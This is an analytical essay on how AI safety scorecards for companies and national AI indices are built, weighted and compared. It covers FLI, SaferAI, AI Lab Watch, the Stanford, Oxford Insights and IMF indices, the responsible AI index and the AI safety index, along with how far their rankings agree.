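This exchange makes the evidence more complete, but it also rewards companies for taking part. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and they acknowledge that the scores depend a good deal on companies' effort. A low score can mean that a company is secretive or that it didn't assign staff to the reporting. The difference may not matter much to a customer who wants to know how a model was made.

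On AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, the companies' ranking changed from one category to the next. For sharing information about risks, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%. For planning for dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind led with 26%, followed by Anthropic with 14%. OpenAI and xAI both got 0%.

Stein-Perlman's criteria for AI Lab Watch also reflect his view of which disclosures are good. He wanted companies to share information about incidents, risks and capabilities, but to withhold some research on making models more capable. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rewards companies for disclosing how they build their models, including the data and computing power they use. A company that published its training methods in full might therefore gain points on the index and lose them on AI Lab Watch.

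### What a rubric gains over a panel

The main advantage of a rubric is that others can check it. Recalculating SaferAI's totals from its published scores gives 34.5% for Anthropic and 33.4% for OpenAI, which matches the printed results. The recalculation also reveals a small mistake in the three criteria on controlling misaligned models. Their printed weights are 40, 40 and 20%, but the published scores fit weights of 30, 40 and 20%, which add up to only 90%. This slightly lowers eight companies' scores in that section and changes no overall score by more than 0.1 points. A similar mistake in the panel's arithmetic could go unnoticed because FLI no longer publishes the numbers.

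The published reasons also reveal mistakes. Stelling and colleagues praise Google DeepMind's many governance bodies in their summary of the company's strengths, and name three of them. Elsewhere in the study, they lower the company's score because its new framework no longer names these bodies.

Even when the arithmetic can be repeated, a second team might give different scores. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published risk identification scores that appear to come from an earlier version of SaferAI's rubric, since the main criteria and weights match. OpenAI scored 10% for justifying the risks it left out, compared with 50% in the later study, and Meta scored 33% for risk identification as a whole, compared with 23%. Stelling and colleagues mention only xAI and Google DeepMind updating their frameworks during the analysis, so the scorers had probably changed their minds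 about the same text or reworded the criteria.

Such changes can affect the ranking, even on one criterion out of 65. Justifying excluded risks is one of the two criteria with the most weight, each worth 5% of the total. If the scorers had given OpenAI 75% for it instead of 50%, which is one step higher, OpenAI would have gained 1.25 points and overtaken Anthropic for first place.

Panels can also draw on rubric scores. FLI published the earlier scores as evidence for an indicator in its own index, so its reviewers could consider them when choosing their letter grades.

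Rubrics generally take more work than panels. The publishers don't report what they spend, but Wan and colleagues needed a year for the 2025 index, while FLI's panel produces two editions a year. One person can run a rubric, as Stein-Perlman did with AI Lab Watch, but such a project can easily end, and he no longer maintains it.

Slow scoring is a problem when companies rewrite their documents often. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists version 3.0 in February 2026 and four more versions by 8 July. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore applies to a policy it has since replaced. FLI's July 2026 panel, by contrast, could consider evidence from the month before. Old scores are still useful as a baseline because someone can apply the same criteria to the new text.

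A panel can respond more flexibly than a rubric to something the rules didn't foresee. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although they note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. FLI's reviewers could have weighed the steps against the conduct, as they did with Meta's whistleblowing policy. SaferAI's rubric has a related weakness. It checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company can score well for defining a danger threshold that is far too high.

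### The judgement that remains

A rubric's designers exercise much of the judgement before scoring begins, when they choose the criteria. An earlier rubric from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58% for their safety policies. SaferAI gave them 34% and 18%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two rubrics scored different documents and applied different standards. The Cambridge centre asked whether companies followed a list of best practices for AI. SaferAI chose a standard from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades, and expected low scores. Readers can't tell much from Anthropic's 34% unless they know what 100% would require.

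The designers also choose the weights. Under SaferAI's rubric, the first company to promise not to interfere with outside testers' findings would gain just under 0.2 points out of 100. Justifying excluded risks carries about 27 times as much weight. Many people worried about companies hiding bad test results would probably give the promise more weight. Stelling and colleagues say they based the weights on their own assessment of each criterion's importance.

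Even when every indicator counts equally, a topic's weight depends on how many indicators the designers divided it into. The 2025 transparency index has twelve indicators on how companies acquire their training data and three on how they process it, according to Wan and colleagues, so the first topic counts four times as much.

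## How countries are ranked on AI capability and AI safety

The arithmetic behind a national AI index is simple, but the ranking depends heavily on how the publisher scales the numbers, fills gaps in the data, sets the weights and takes the average.

### Turning statistics into a score

The usual way to put different statistics on a common scale is min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country 0, the highest 100 and the others a score in proportion:

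score = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Where more of something is worse, the publisher subtracts the result from 100.

With this formula, a country's score depends on how other countries do. Stanford HAI uses it for its AI vibrancy tool, which includes private investment in AI. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) puts that investment at $67.2 billion for the United States and $7.8 billion for China in 2023. If the lowest country invested close to nothing, China would score about 12 on investment. By 2025, Chinese investment had risen to $12.4 billion and American investment to $285.9 billion, according to Infobae's *Cuáles son los 36 países que están liderando el desarrollo* (2026). On the same assumption, China's score would fall to about 4, even though it invested 60% more.

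The Global Index on Responsible AI avoids this problem in its policy indicators by dividing a country's points by a fixed maximum, the most any country could get. A country's score therefore changes only when its own policies do.

Every index also has gaps in its data. Stanford fills them with the median of all countries for that year, so a country with no data on an indicator gets a middling score. The responsible AI index mostly uses the average of countries in the same region and income group. Palestine lacked eight of the 15 statistics that this index takes from other sources, and much of that part of its score is therefore based on other countries' data. Oxford Insights used similar averages in an earlier edition, but left out seven countries that had data for fewer than half of the indicators, including North Korea and Monaco, according to *Data Critique*, a project at the University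 of California, Los Angeles. Filling the gaps keeps small and poor countries in a ranking, but hides how little data the publisher has on them.

The weights are mostly a matter of opinion. At Stanford, four senior team members each chose weights for the indicators and for the pillars (groups of indicators), and the tool uses the median. They considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave both a lower weight because the data covered some countries poorly. A low weight can therefore mean either that the team thought a topic was less important or that the data on it was poor.

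Finally, the publisher averages the scores. The arithmetic mean adds them up and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the root, which is the square root if there are two scores. Suppose two countries have scores for research and for safeguards:

| Country | Research | Safeguards | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | (90 + 10) ÷ 2 = 50 | √(90 × 10) = 30 |
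| B | 45 | 45 | (45 + 45) ÷ 2 = 45 | √(45 × 45) = 45 |

Country A ranks first under the arithmetic mean, and country B ranks first under the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean lets a strength fully make up for a weakness. This is reasonable for a measure of total AI activity, but less so for safeguards, where one missing piece can make the others useless.

Stanford, the IMF and the responsible AI index all use the arithmetic mean. With a geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole score zero. When the responsible AI index's publishers tested a geometric version, they added 50 to every score before averaging and subtracted it afterwards. Country B would still score higher under that version, but only by 45 to 42.

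### Counting AI activity

Capability rankings measure how much AI a country produces and the resources it has to produce it. In 2024, Stanford's tool had eight pillars, with indicators ranging from journal articles and patents to supercomputers. Its main ranking uses national totals for many of these indicators, which favours large countries. Per person, Luxembourg ranked first for 2023, followed by Singapore and the United States.

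Some of the pillars measure much less than their names suggest. The responsible AI pillar counts papers on the subject submitted to six academic conferences, and Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully represent how responsibly a country uses AI. The education pillar counts AI degree programmes taught in English, so a country gets no credit for teaching AI in Chinese or French.

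In 2025 Stanford cut the indicators used for scoring from 42 to 23 and merged education, diversity and workforce data into a talent pillar, according to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. The new ranking, based on 2024 data, gives the United States 78.60 points, China 36.95 and India 21.59. France fell from sixth to 13th and Germany from eighth to 15th, but the ranks don't show how much of this is due to the new indicators. India rose from fourth to third although its score fell by four points. AI Spectrum India instead reported a rise from seventh, probably because Stanford had recalculated the earlier year's ranking with the new method.

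Below the top few countries, small differences in score can mean large differences in rank. Infobae reports that the United Kingdom ranked fifth with 16.64 points and Brazil ranked 16th with 12.74.

China's Institute of Scientific and Technical Information also ranks the United States first and China second, but in its index the American lead shrank from 22 points in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, according to Liu. In Stanford's published rankings, the lead grew from 30 points for 2023 to 42 for 2024. Whether China appears to be catching up depends a good deal on which indicators an index uses. The Chinese index includes patents per head and the activity of open-source projects, on which China has gained quickly. Four of Stanford's 2024 indicators were about investment, where the American lead is very large.

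Tortoise Media's Global AI Index groups its indicators under implementation, innovation and investment. Fattorini and colleagues, who built a competing tool, point out that the index includes broad statistics such as total public spending on research and development. They also say that its data isn't public. If so, outsiders can't recalculate its scores with different weights, although they can do this with Stanford's.

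### Readiness and the value of a strategy

A readiness index measures how well placed a country is to use AI. The IMF's index covers digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. A country with good schools and fast internet could score well without using much AI.

Oxford Insights used to assess how ready a government was to use AI in public services. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) assess more broadly how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. Their 69 indicators fall into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

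The 2024 edition had three pillars, which The Tashkent Times lists as government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. If the pillars count equally in both editions, each is now a sixth of the score instead of a third. Policy capacity, governance and public sector adoption, which are mostly about what the government itself does, would together make up half the score, compared with a third for the old government pillar. Equal weights are easy to explain, but they imply that every pillar matters equally, however many the publisher chooses.

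China's rank changed considerably with the new method. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that China ranked 23rd in 2024 and sixth in the version published in December 2025. A month later Oxford Insights replaced that version with one that ranked China eighth. Iida and colleagues think even this is too low, because China's government discloses little about its AI projects. They deserve credit for saying so, but a reader who sees only the ranks won't know about this problem.

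Many indices treat a published strategy as evidence that a government can do what the strategy says. One of Stanford's 2024 indicators was whether a country had a national AI strategy. If this is scored as yes or no, min-max scaling turns it into 100 or 0, so publishing a strategy adds as many points on that indicator as rising from last in the world to first adds on the supercomputer indicator, though the two may be weighted differently.

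The Philippines shows how this can affect a country's overall result. It ranked 49th in the December version of Oxford Insights' index with 57.76 points, although Cruz reports that it scored low on infrastructure and resilience. Its best pillar was policy capacity, with 84.5 points, according to Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026). If the pillars count equally, the other five average about 52.

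For policy capacity, Iida and colleagues expect a government to have policy documents, back its strategy with resources and cooperate internationally. But they report that many countries still lack dedicated funding for AI, so high policy scores probably overstate what some governments can carry out.

### Scoring laws and programmes

The Global Index on Responsible AI measures governance, meaning the rules and institutions that are supposed to protect people's rights as AI spreads. Its second edition has 38 indicators (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026, *Global Index on Responsible AI*). Of these, 37 belong to five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion, ethics, labour, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services.

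Within each dimension, government policy has a weight of 0.6, the work of civil society organisations 0.1 and enabling conditions, such as the rule of law, 0.3. A country that scores 50, 20 and 80 on these would get 0.6 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 56. The weights are based on an exercise for the first edition in which the publisher's core team divided 100 points between the pillars.

The last indicator is a penalty for governments that use AI in ways that count as unacceptable under the index, such as social scoring. One documented case lowers a government's score by 4%, and four or more lower it by 10%. The penalty applies to 35 of the 135 countries. A government that suppresses its press may escape the penalty, since researchers need public evidence.

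For each of 17 policy topics, local researchers look for laws and other documents, which can earn up to 16 points, and for programmes, which can earn up to 6. A binding law starts with 12 points, a guideline with 7 and a draft with 1. The document can earn a few more points for features such as broad scope and coverage of the topic. The table applies these rules to five imaginary governments.

| What the government has on a topic | Points out of 22 | Score out of 100 |
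|---|---|---|
| An ideal binding law and three programmes | 22 | 100 |
| The same law and no programmes | 16 | 73 |
| An ideal guideline and no programmes | 9 | 41 |
| Three programmes and no document | 6 | 27 |
| An ideal draft and no programmes | 3 | 14 |

A guideline that nobody follows can therefore score higher than three working programmes. Including a budget in a policy adds only a quarter of a point. A government can even lose points by doing more, because researchers average the scores when they record two documents on a topic. A government with the ideal law would drop from 73 to 57 if it also issued the ideal guideline.

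Adeleke and colleagues state that the index "does not directly assess the effectiveness" of the measures it counts. Starting with documents is reasonable because researchers in 135 countries can find and check them. A binding law also does more than state an intention, because people can go to court over it. The index accepts the European Union's AI Act in place of a national law, which probably helps explain why eight of the top ten countries are EU members.

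The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has also introduced a governance index. It uses 28 indicators to assess how far its members have implemented the OECD's own recommendation on AI.

The Google-sponsored Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026 draws instead on a survey of 3,335 public servants, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* (2026). France ranks last of the ten countries in this index, though it ranks fourth on the responsible AI index. Nearly 45% of French public servants said they never use AI at work, according to The News International's *Which countries are worst and best in public sector AI race?*.

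The two results are compatible, because a country can regulate AI carefully and use little of it. But readers would be wrong to infer from France's fourth place that its government is good at using AI. Surveys can also mislead. Saudi officials, whose answers put their country first, may feel less free than French officials to criticize a government priority. And a company that sells AI has an interest in treating more use as better.

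Documents can also understate governments' use of AI. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* surveyed 60 economies and found that officials' access to AI is growing faster than formal guidance on using it. An index based only on official programmes would miss much of this.

### The Global Index for AI Safety

Safety makes up a small part of most of these indices. In the responsible AI index, the indicator on the safety and security of AI systems accounts for 3% of the score before any penalty. *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ranks countries only on AI safety.

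The safety index builds on the framework of the AGILE Index, which the same Beijing research group launched in February 2024 to compare AI governance in general. AGILE began with 14 countries, and its 2025 edition has four pillars. The safety index came out in February 2025, covers 40 countries and has six pillars of its own.

| Pillar | Evidence | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | A cybersecurity index and a count of AI incidents | 7,979 incidents in the first ten months of 2024, against 366 in 2022 |
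| National institutions | AI safety institutes and similar bodies | Nine countries had one |
| Governance instruments | Laws and technical or policy frameworks | 17 countries had at least one |
| Research | Papers and patents on AI safety | China and the United States each wrote over 28% of the papers |
| International participation | Ten declarations, meetings and dialogues | The United States took part in all ten, and five countries in none |
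| Existential safety | Government plans and company grades | No government had a plan |

The United States came first with 76.0 points, followed by the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7), South Korea (70.3), Japan (66.6) and Singapore (65.1). Canada and France came next. These eight countries and Argentina, in 13th place, were the only ones with a national AI safety body. Having such a body probably had a strong effect on the ranking, though Zeng and colleagues don't say how much weight each pillar carries.

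Argentina ranked ahead of Italy, India and Switzerland, which is hard to defend. The index lists no AI safety law or framework for Argentina and no participation in any of the ten international activities. The country's safety body is a government unit that uses AI to fight crime, which has little to do with making AI systems safe.

The pillar on laws has a similar weakness. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the laws they count are about cybersecurity and information security. The American entry is a 2015 bill on sharing information about cyber threats. The list omits the EU's AI Act, which applies directly to general-purpose AI models. This probably helps explain why Italy ranks 14th and Ireland 29th, while the responsible AI index, which counts the Act, ranks them second and third. There is also a mistake. The text includes New Zealand among nine countries with both a law and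 a framework, but the appendix lists no law for New Zealand and lists both for Singapore.

The count of incidents can also be misleading. A country with more reported incidents gets a lower score, so it can lose points because it uses more AI or because its journalists report more of what goes wrong.

Even with better data, a safety ranking would differ from the others because it measures something else. Norway ranks first of 135 countries on responsible AI, 28th of 40 on safety and 30th of 36 on Stanford's measure of AI activity. All three results could be roughly right, because Norway has strong legal protections, had no AI safety institute in early 2025 and has a fairly small AI industry.

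The last pillar covers existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster. Government plans make up 60% of its score, and Zeng and colleagues found none in any of the 40 countries. They don't explain what would have counted as a plan, but the finding seems right for the time. Britain's AI Safety Institute was already testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities, which some people would consider a start, but testing a model is different from having a plan for what to do if the results are alarming.

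The other 40% comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades for companies' existential safety strategies. The highest grade was Anthropic's D+. Google DeepMind, which the index counts as British, got a D. If a D is worth a quarter of full marks, it would earn the United Kingdom about 10 of the pillar's 100 points. Because the index reuses the institute's grades, the two publishers' low marks for existential safety are not fully independent.

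FLI had graded companies from only three countries, the United States, the United Kingdom and China, so the other 37 countries scored zero on this pillar. They still got between 15.8 and 70.3 points overall because they earned points on the other five pillars. With a geometric mean, all 37 would have scored zero overall.

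## How far the rankings agree, and how weights change them

National AI indices disagree more than their similar names suggest. Company scorecards seem to agree more, but few companies appear in more than one of them, and the publishers rely on some of the same evidence.

### National indices

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared seven national indices by correlating countries' scores. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line. A correlation of 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative correlation means that countries that score high on one index tend to score low on the other.

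The average correlation between pairs of indices was 0.47 across five indices: those of Oxford Insights, the IMF and Stanford, the Global AI Index, and the OECD's Going Digital indicators. Adding AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered the average to 0.33, so the 11 extra pairs must have averaged about 0.2. The correlations varied widely from pair to pair.

| Pair of indices | Correlation |
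|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Global AI Index and Stanford | 0.88 |
| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | 0.50 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Global AI Index and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford | -0.44 |

Levy Yeyati overstates his result when he concludes that the rankings often disagree as much as they agree. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two indices with a correlation of 0.47 put about two thirds of all pairs of countries in the same order, compared with half for two unrelated indices. At a correlation of 0.93, the share is about 88%.

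He points out that Going Digital covers digital development in general, so the 0.05 correlation is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. The -0.44 correlation is somewhat suspect. The United States is far ahead of every other country on Stanford's tool and ranked fifth of 138 on responsible AI, while the United Kingdom ranked third on Stanford's tool and fourth on responsible AI. Countries near the top of both lists should pull the correlation up, especially one with such an extreme Stanford score. His data may also contain duplicates, since one comparison counts 306 countries outside Latin America for an Oxford Insights index that he says covers 183 in total. Someone should rerun the calculation before anyone relies on the exact figures.

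He also measured the gap between each country's best and worst rank. The table shows the ranks behind these gaps.

| Index (countries listed) | India | China | Estonia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index (83) | 10 | 2 | 32 | 4 | 1 |
| Stanford (36) | 4 | 2 | 32 | 3 | 1 |
| Oxford Insights (183) | 45 | 23 | 21 | 5 | 1 |
| OECD Going Digital (44) | 25 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 5 |
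| IMF (191) | 65 | 29 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| AGILE (40) | 34 | 1 | not rated | 5 | 2 |
| Responsible AI (138) | 25 | 32 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Gap between best and worst | 61 | 31 | 30 | 12 | 4 |

Some of these gaps mostly reflect the lengths of the lists. India's gap runs from fourth of 36 to 65th of 191, but 65th is only about a third of the way down that list. Relative to list length, its worst result is 34th of 40 on AGILE, which doesn't affect the gap because 34 falls between 4 and 65. China is in the top quarter of every list, so its 31-place gap overstates the disagreement. Estonia's 30-place gap reflects a real disagreement, because it ranks second of 44 on the OECD's indicators and 32nd of 36 on Stanford's, where national totals favour large countries.

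Levy Yeyati warns that differences in coverage and timing may explain some of the low correlations. Stanford's tool covers a fairly select group of countries, and correlations tend to be lower among similar countries. The IMF and Oxford Insights cover both the richest and the poorest countries, which probably raises the correlation between their results, as would any international datasets that both use. Rescaling scores from 0–1 to 0–100 doesn't change a correlation, so Levy Yeyati is wrong to list different scales as another possible cause.

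He compared editions from 2023 to 2025. Stanford, Oxford Insights and the publisher of the responsible AI index have all changed their methods considerably since those editions, so the correlations could now be higher or lower.

### Company scorecards

Only five companies have scores from both FLI's index and SaferAI's paper. The table gives each company's score, with its rank among the five in brackets.

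| Company | FLI, July 2026 | FLI, December 2025 | SaferAI's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1) | 2.67 (1) | 34% (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2) | 2.31 (2) | 33% (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3) | 2.08 (3) | 20% (4) |
| Meta | 1.32 (4) | 1.10 (5) | 21% (3) |
| xAI | 0.65 (5) | 1.17 (4) | 16% (5) |
| Rank correlation with SaferAI | 0.9 | 0.7 | |

A rank correlation compares companies' positions and ignores the size of the gaps between them:

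rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of companies. Only Google DeepMind and Meta trade places between FLI's July 2026 scores and SaferAI's. Each moves by one rank, so the squared rank differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9.

With five companies, this correlation proves little. Of the 120 possible orders, five would give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so two publishers ranking at random would agree this well about 4% of the time. They would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The result also depends on small differences in score. SaferAI puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind by about one point out of 100, and reversing that lead would raise the correlation to 1.

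The 0.9 correlation comes from comparing 2025 frameworks, which Stelling and colleagues scored, with FLI's July 2026 grades. FLI's 2025 editions are a fairer comparison, and using them lowers the correlation to 0.7. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published that December, rank the five companies in the same order, with xAI ahead of Meta. Meta overtook xAI only in July 2026, when FLI credited it with a more detailed safety framework.

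Rankings can also hide large differences in scores. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's framework leaves the company more discretion. AI Lab Watch covers much more than frameworks, including safety research. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" in AI Lab Watch, though he thought them much better than any existing substitute.

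SaferAI's own scores have also changed considerably. Meta fell from 33% to 23% on identifying risks, and from first of five companies to third, apparently without changing its framework. The drop came largely from its score for modelling risks, which was 69% in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), an evidence sheet for the institute's reviewers, and 41% in SaferAI's later paper. xAI rose from 5% to 22%, though it had published a new framework in between. If one publisher's scores can change this much within months, a near-perfect match between two publishers is probably partly luck.

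### Shared evidence

Agreement is most convincing when publishers reach it independently. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, though its own reviewers do the grading. The institute takes much of its record of companies' technical safety research from AI Lab Watch, adding newer papers and companies that the tracker doesn't cover. Four of its nine indicators on current harms are benchmarks that other organisations run.

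If reviewers gave equal weight to the indicators within each domain, this borrowed material would account for about 28% of the overall score. It is sensible for FLI to reuse the relevant passages SaferAI has already extracted rather than read every framework from scratch. But if SaferAI overlooks a passage, FLI's reviewers may never see it, and both could mark the company down because of SaferAI's mistake.

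This sharing doesn't seem to explain why the rankings are similar. Without the safety frameworks domain, the averages of FLI's remaining letter grades are 2.52 for Anthropic, 2.06 for OpenAI, 1.94 for Google DeepMind, 0.92 for Meta and 0.34 for xAI. The order is the same, so the rank correlation with SaferAI would still be 0.9. But the two scorecards still aren't fully independent, because both publishers rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. A company that documents its work well is likely to do well on both, whatever it does in practice.

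### Changing the weights and the average

A publisher can test how much a ranking depends on its method by recalculating it in other reasonable ways. Adeleke and colleagues did this for the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI. They tried all 42 combinations of seven ways of scaling the data, three sets of weights and two kinds of average, plus five methods that compare only countries' positions.

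Leaving out any single indicator changed the rankings little. The share of low-carbon energy had the largest effect, which is surprising for an index of AI governance. Removing it moved countries by a combined 34 places, or about a quarter of a place per country. Removing cultural and linguistic diversity moved them by a combined 30 places, and removing access to redress by 24.

Changing the weights mattered more. Equal weights more than triple civil society's 10% share, and the data on civil society is weaker. Using a geometric average, which penalises uneven scores, had an even larger effect, especially with equal weights, because many countries score zero on the survey indicators.

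Even with linear scaling, only about a third of countries stayed within a range of five places, and about a third moved across more than ten. Ranks were least stable in the middle of the table, where about half the countries had ranges that wide. Norway ranked first every time. The United States, officially 27th, ranged from 21st to 33rd, and India, officially 46th, from 37th to 55th. China's official rank of 42nd is near the top of its range, which was 40th to 72nd, while South Africa's official rank of 77th is near the bottom of its range, which was 48th to 79th.

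These published ranges are probably too narrow. They come from 15 versions of the index, all using linear scaling and the arithmetic average, and leave out each country's highest and lowest rank. None uses the geometric average, which was one of the choices that changed the ranking most. Adeleke and colleagues exclude it because it departs from the index's own method, and reasonably argue that arithmetic averages suit a field where many countries have barely started. But readers need to see its effect to judge how far the ranking depends on the publisher's choices.

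The ranges also don't cover changes between editions. The United States ranked fifth in the 2024 edition, but the best rank in its 2026 range is 21st. Some of that fall may reflect changes in policy, but the publisher also redesigned the index.

The company scorecards can be tested in a similar way. In FLI's July 2026 letter grades, Anthropic matches or beats OpenAI in every domain, OpenAI matches or beats Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind beats Meta. Based on the letters alone, no set of domain weights could change the order of these four. The top three share a letter on risk assessment, however, so slight differences hidden by the missing decimals could leave some room for their order to change. Weights matter more for lower-ranked companies. Without the current harms domain, where xAI got an F, its average would put it fifth instead of seventh, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

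SaferAI's ranking is more sensitive to the weights. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic if governance counted for less than about 19% of the score instead of 25%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally. Someone who thinks a company's safeguards matter more than its governance could reasonably put OpenAI first. If risk treatment were left out, xAI, which scored 5% on it, would pass Google DeepMind.

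### Where disagreement comes from

Differences in weights caused little of the disagreement among ESG ratings, which score companies' environmental, social and governance performance for investors. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. Correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, not far above the average for the five AI indices. Credit ratings, which all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, have a correlation of 0.99.

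Berg and his coauthors sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They could then split the disagreement into three parts:

- Measurement (56%): agencies measure the same topic differently. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- Scope (38%): agencies cover different topics. One might include lobbying while another leaves it out.
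- Weight (6%): agencies disagree about how much a topic should count.

The split depends on how broad the categories are. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that if only identical indicators counted as covering the same topic, all the disagreement would be about scope. But they got similar results with another set of categories and with data from a different year, so their finding that weights account for only a small share of the disagreement is probably robust.

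Nobody seems to have done the same analysis for AI scorecards, and with only five companies in common it would not be very informative. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch seem to differ on Meta mostly because they assess different things. The changes in SaferAI's own scores for Meta reflect how it measured. Changing the weights has little effect on a ranking when the same companies lead on everything, as in the upper half of FLI's table, and more when companies have different strengths, as on SaferAI's rubric.

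Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", often called a halo effect. A company that got a high score from an agency in one category was more likely to get high scores from that agency in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after they accounted for which company and which category an agency was rating. FLI's panel could easily have the same problem, because a reviewer who grades several domains may carry a general opinion of a company from one to the next. In FLI's grades, the top four companies keep the same order in every domain apart from ties. A halo effect would produce that pattern, but so would real differences in how careful the companies are. FLI could look for a halo effect by comparing reviewers who graded many domains with those who graded only one or two.

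Ratings can be useful even when they disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores still contain useful information, especially about stock returns. They opposed standardising the ratings because this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. The case against a single standard is probably stronger for AI scorecards, which are much newer. Averaging several scorecards would reduce the errors that publishers make independently, but not the errors they share.

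### When disagreement is harmless

Publishers often reply that their scores differ because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues make this argument about the company scorecards, which they say "complement rather than contradict each other".

Rankings sometimes differ because they measure different things. In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani (2025) scored AI developers on pluralism, meaning how much the people affected by AI can influence how companies develop and use it. OpenAI came first with 0.32 out of 1 and Anthropic second with 0.20. Mistral, which came last on FLI's safety index, scored about the same as Google DeepMind. These results don't conflict with FLI's, because a company can consult the public widely and still test its models badly. The pluralism scores are based on little evidence, since Mushkani had data on only about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI and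 28% for Anthropic.

The reply is much weaker when indices share a label, as with AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which are both presented as measures of AI governance. In the editions that Levy Yeyati compared, China ranked first of 40 countries on AGILE and 32nd of 138 on the responsible AI index. India ranked 34th on AGILE, near the bottom, and 25th on the responsible AI index, in the top fifth. The methods explain some of the difference, since AGILE also gives credit for AI development and the responsible AI index concentrates on human rights. But a minister who reads that India is good or bad at governing AI won't know which meaning of governance the publisher used.

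Indices with different labels can also measure similar things. Levy Yeyati distinguishes readiness, a country's capacity to adopt AI, from preparedness, its capacity to adapt to the disruption AI causes. He says Oxford Insights' index measures readiness and the IMF's measures preparedness. Yet the two indices correlate at 0.93, the highest correlation he reports, and their infrastructure scores correlate at 0.92. It seems more likely that both indices mostly measure something more general, such as how well a country's institutions and networks work, than that countries good at adopting AI are nearly always good at coping with it.

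The reply also fails when indices disagree about the same component. The average correlation between six indices' scores for innovation and research was 0.58, higher than for their overall scores but still modest. Correlations between pairs ranged from 0.86 (the Global AI Index and Stanford) to 0.02 (Stanford and the IMF). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the IMF's component also includes economic integration, which may favour small, open economies.

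The indices agreed more on infrastructure than on governance. The correlations that Levy Yeyati publishes between different publishers' components average about 0.64 for infrastructure and 0.36 for governance. Some of the governance correlations are negative, such as the -0.40 between AGILE's score for a country's governance environment and the responsible AI index's score for government actions. This could happen if AGILE, like the same group's safety index, counts reported AI incidents against a country, since countries with active governments may also report more incidents.

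ESG ratings show a similar pattern. The correlation between different publishers' scores averages 0.53 for environment and 0.30 for governance. Publishers can count internet connections or tonnes of carbon in much the same way, but each has to decide for itself what good governance looks like.

Among the components that company scorecards share, safety frameworks show the clearest disagreement. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators to grade them, but its July 2026 panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while SaferAI ranked Meta higher. The gap is small on both scorecards, and both companies had updated their frameworks since SaferAI scored them. SaferAI could largely settle whether the reversal came from the updates or from the judges by applying its rubric to the versions that FLI's panel read.

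## Whether a higher score means safer practice

Rankings may not show which company is safer, even if they agree with each other and stay much the same when their weights change. A scorecard can measure a company's disclosures, its promises, its actions or the harm that results, and a company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

| What a score may reflect | Example of an indicator | Why it can mislead |
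|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Whether the company publishes its models' standing instructions | A careful company may publish little |
| Promises | Whether its safety framework limits acceptable risk | The company may break the promise |
| Practice | Whether outsiders test a model before release | The evidence usually comes from the company |
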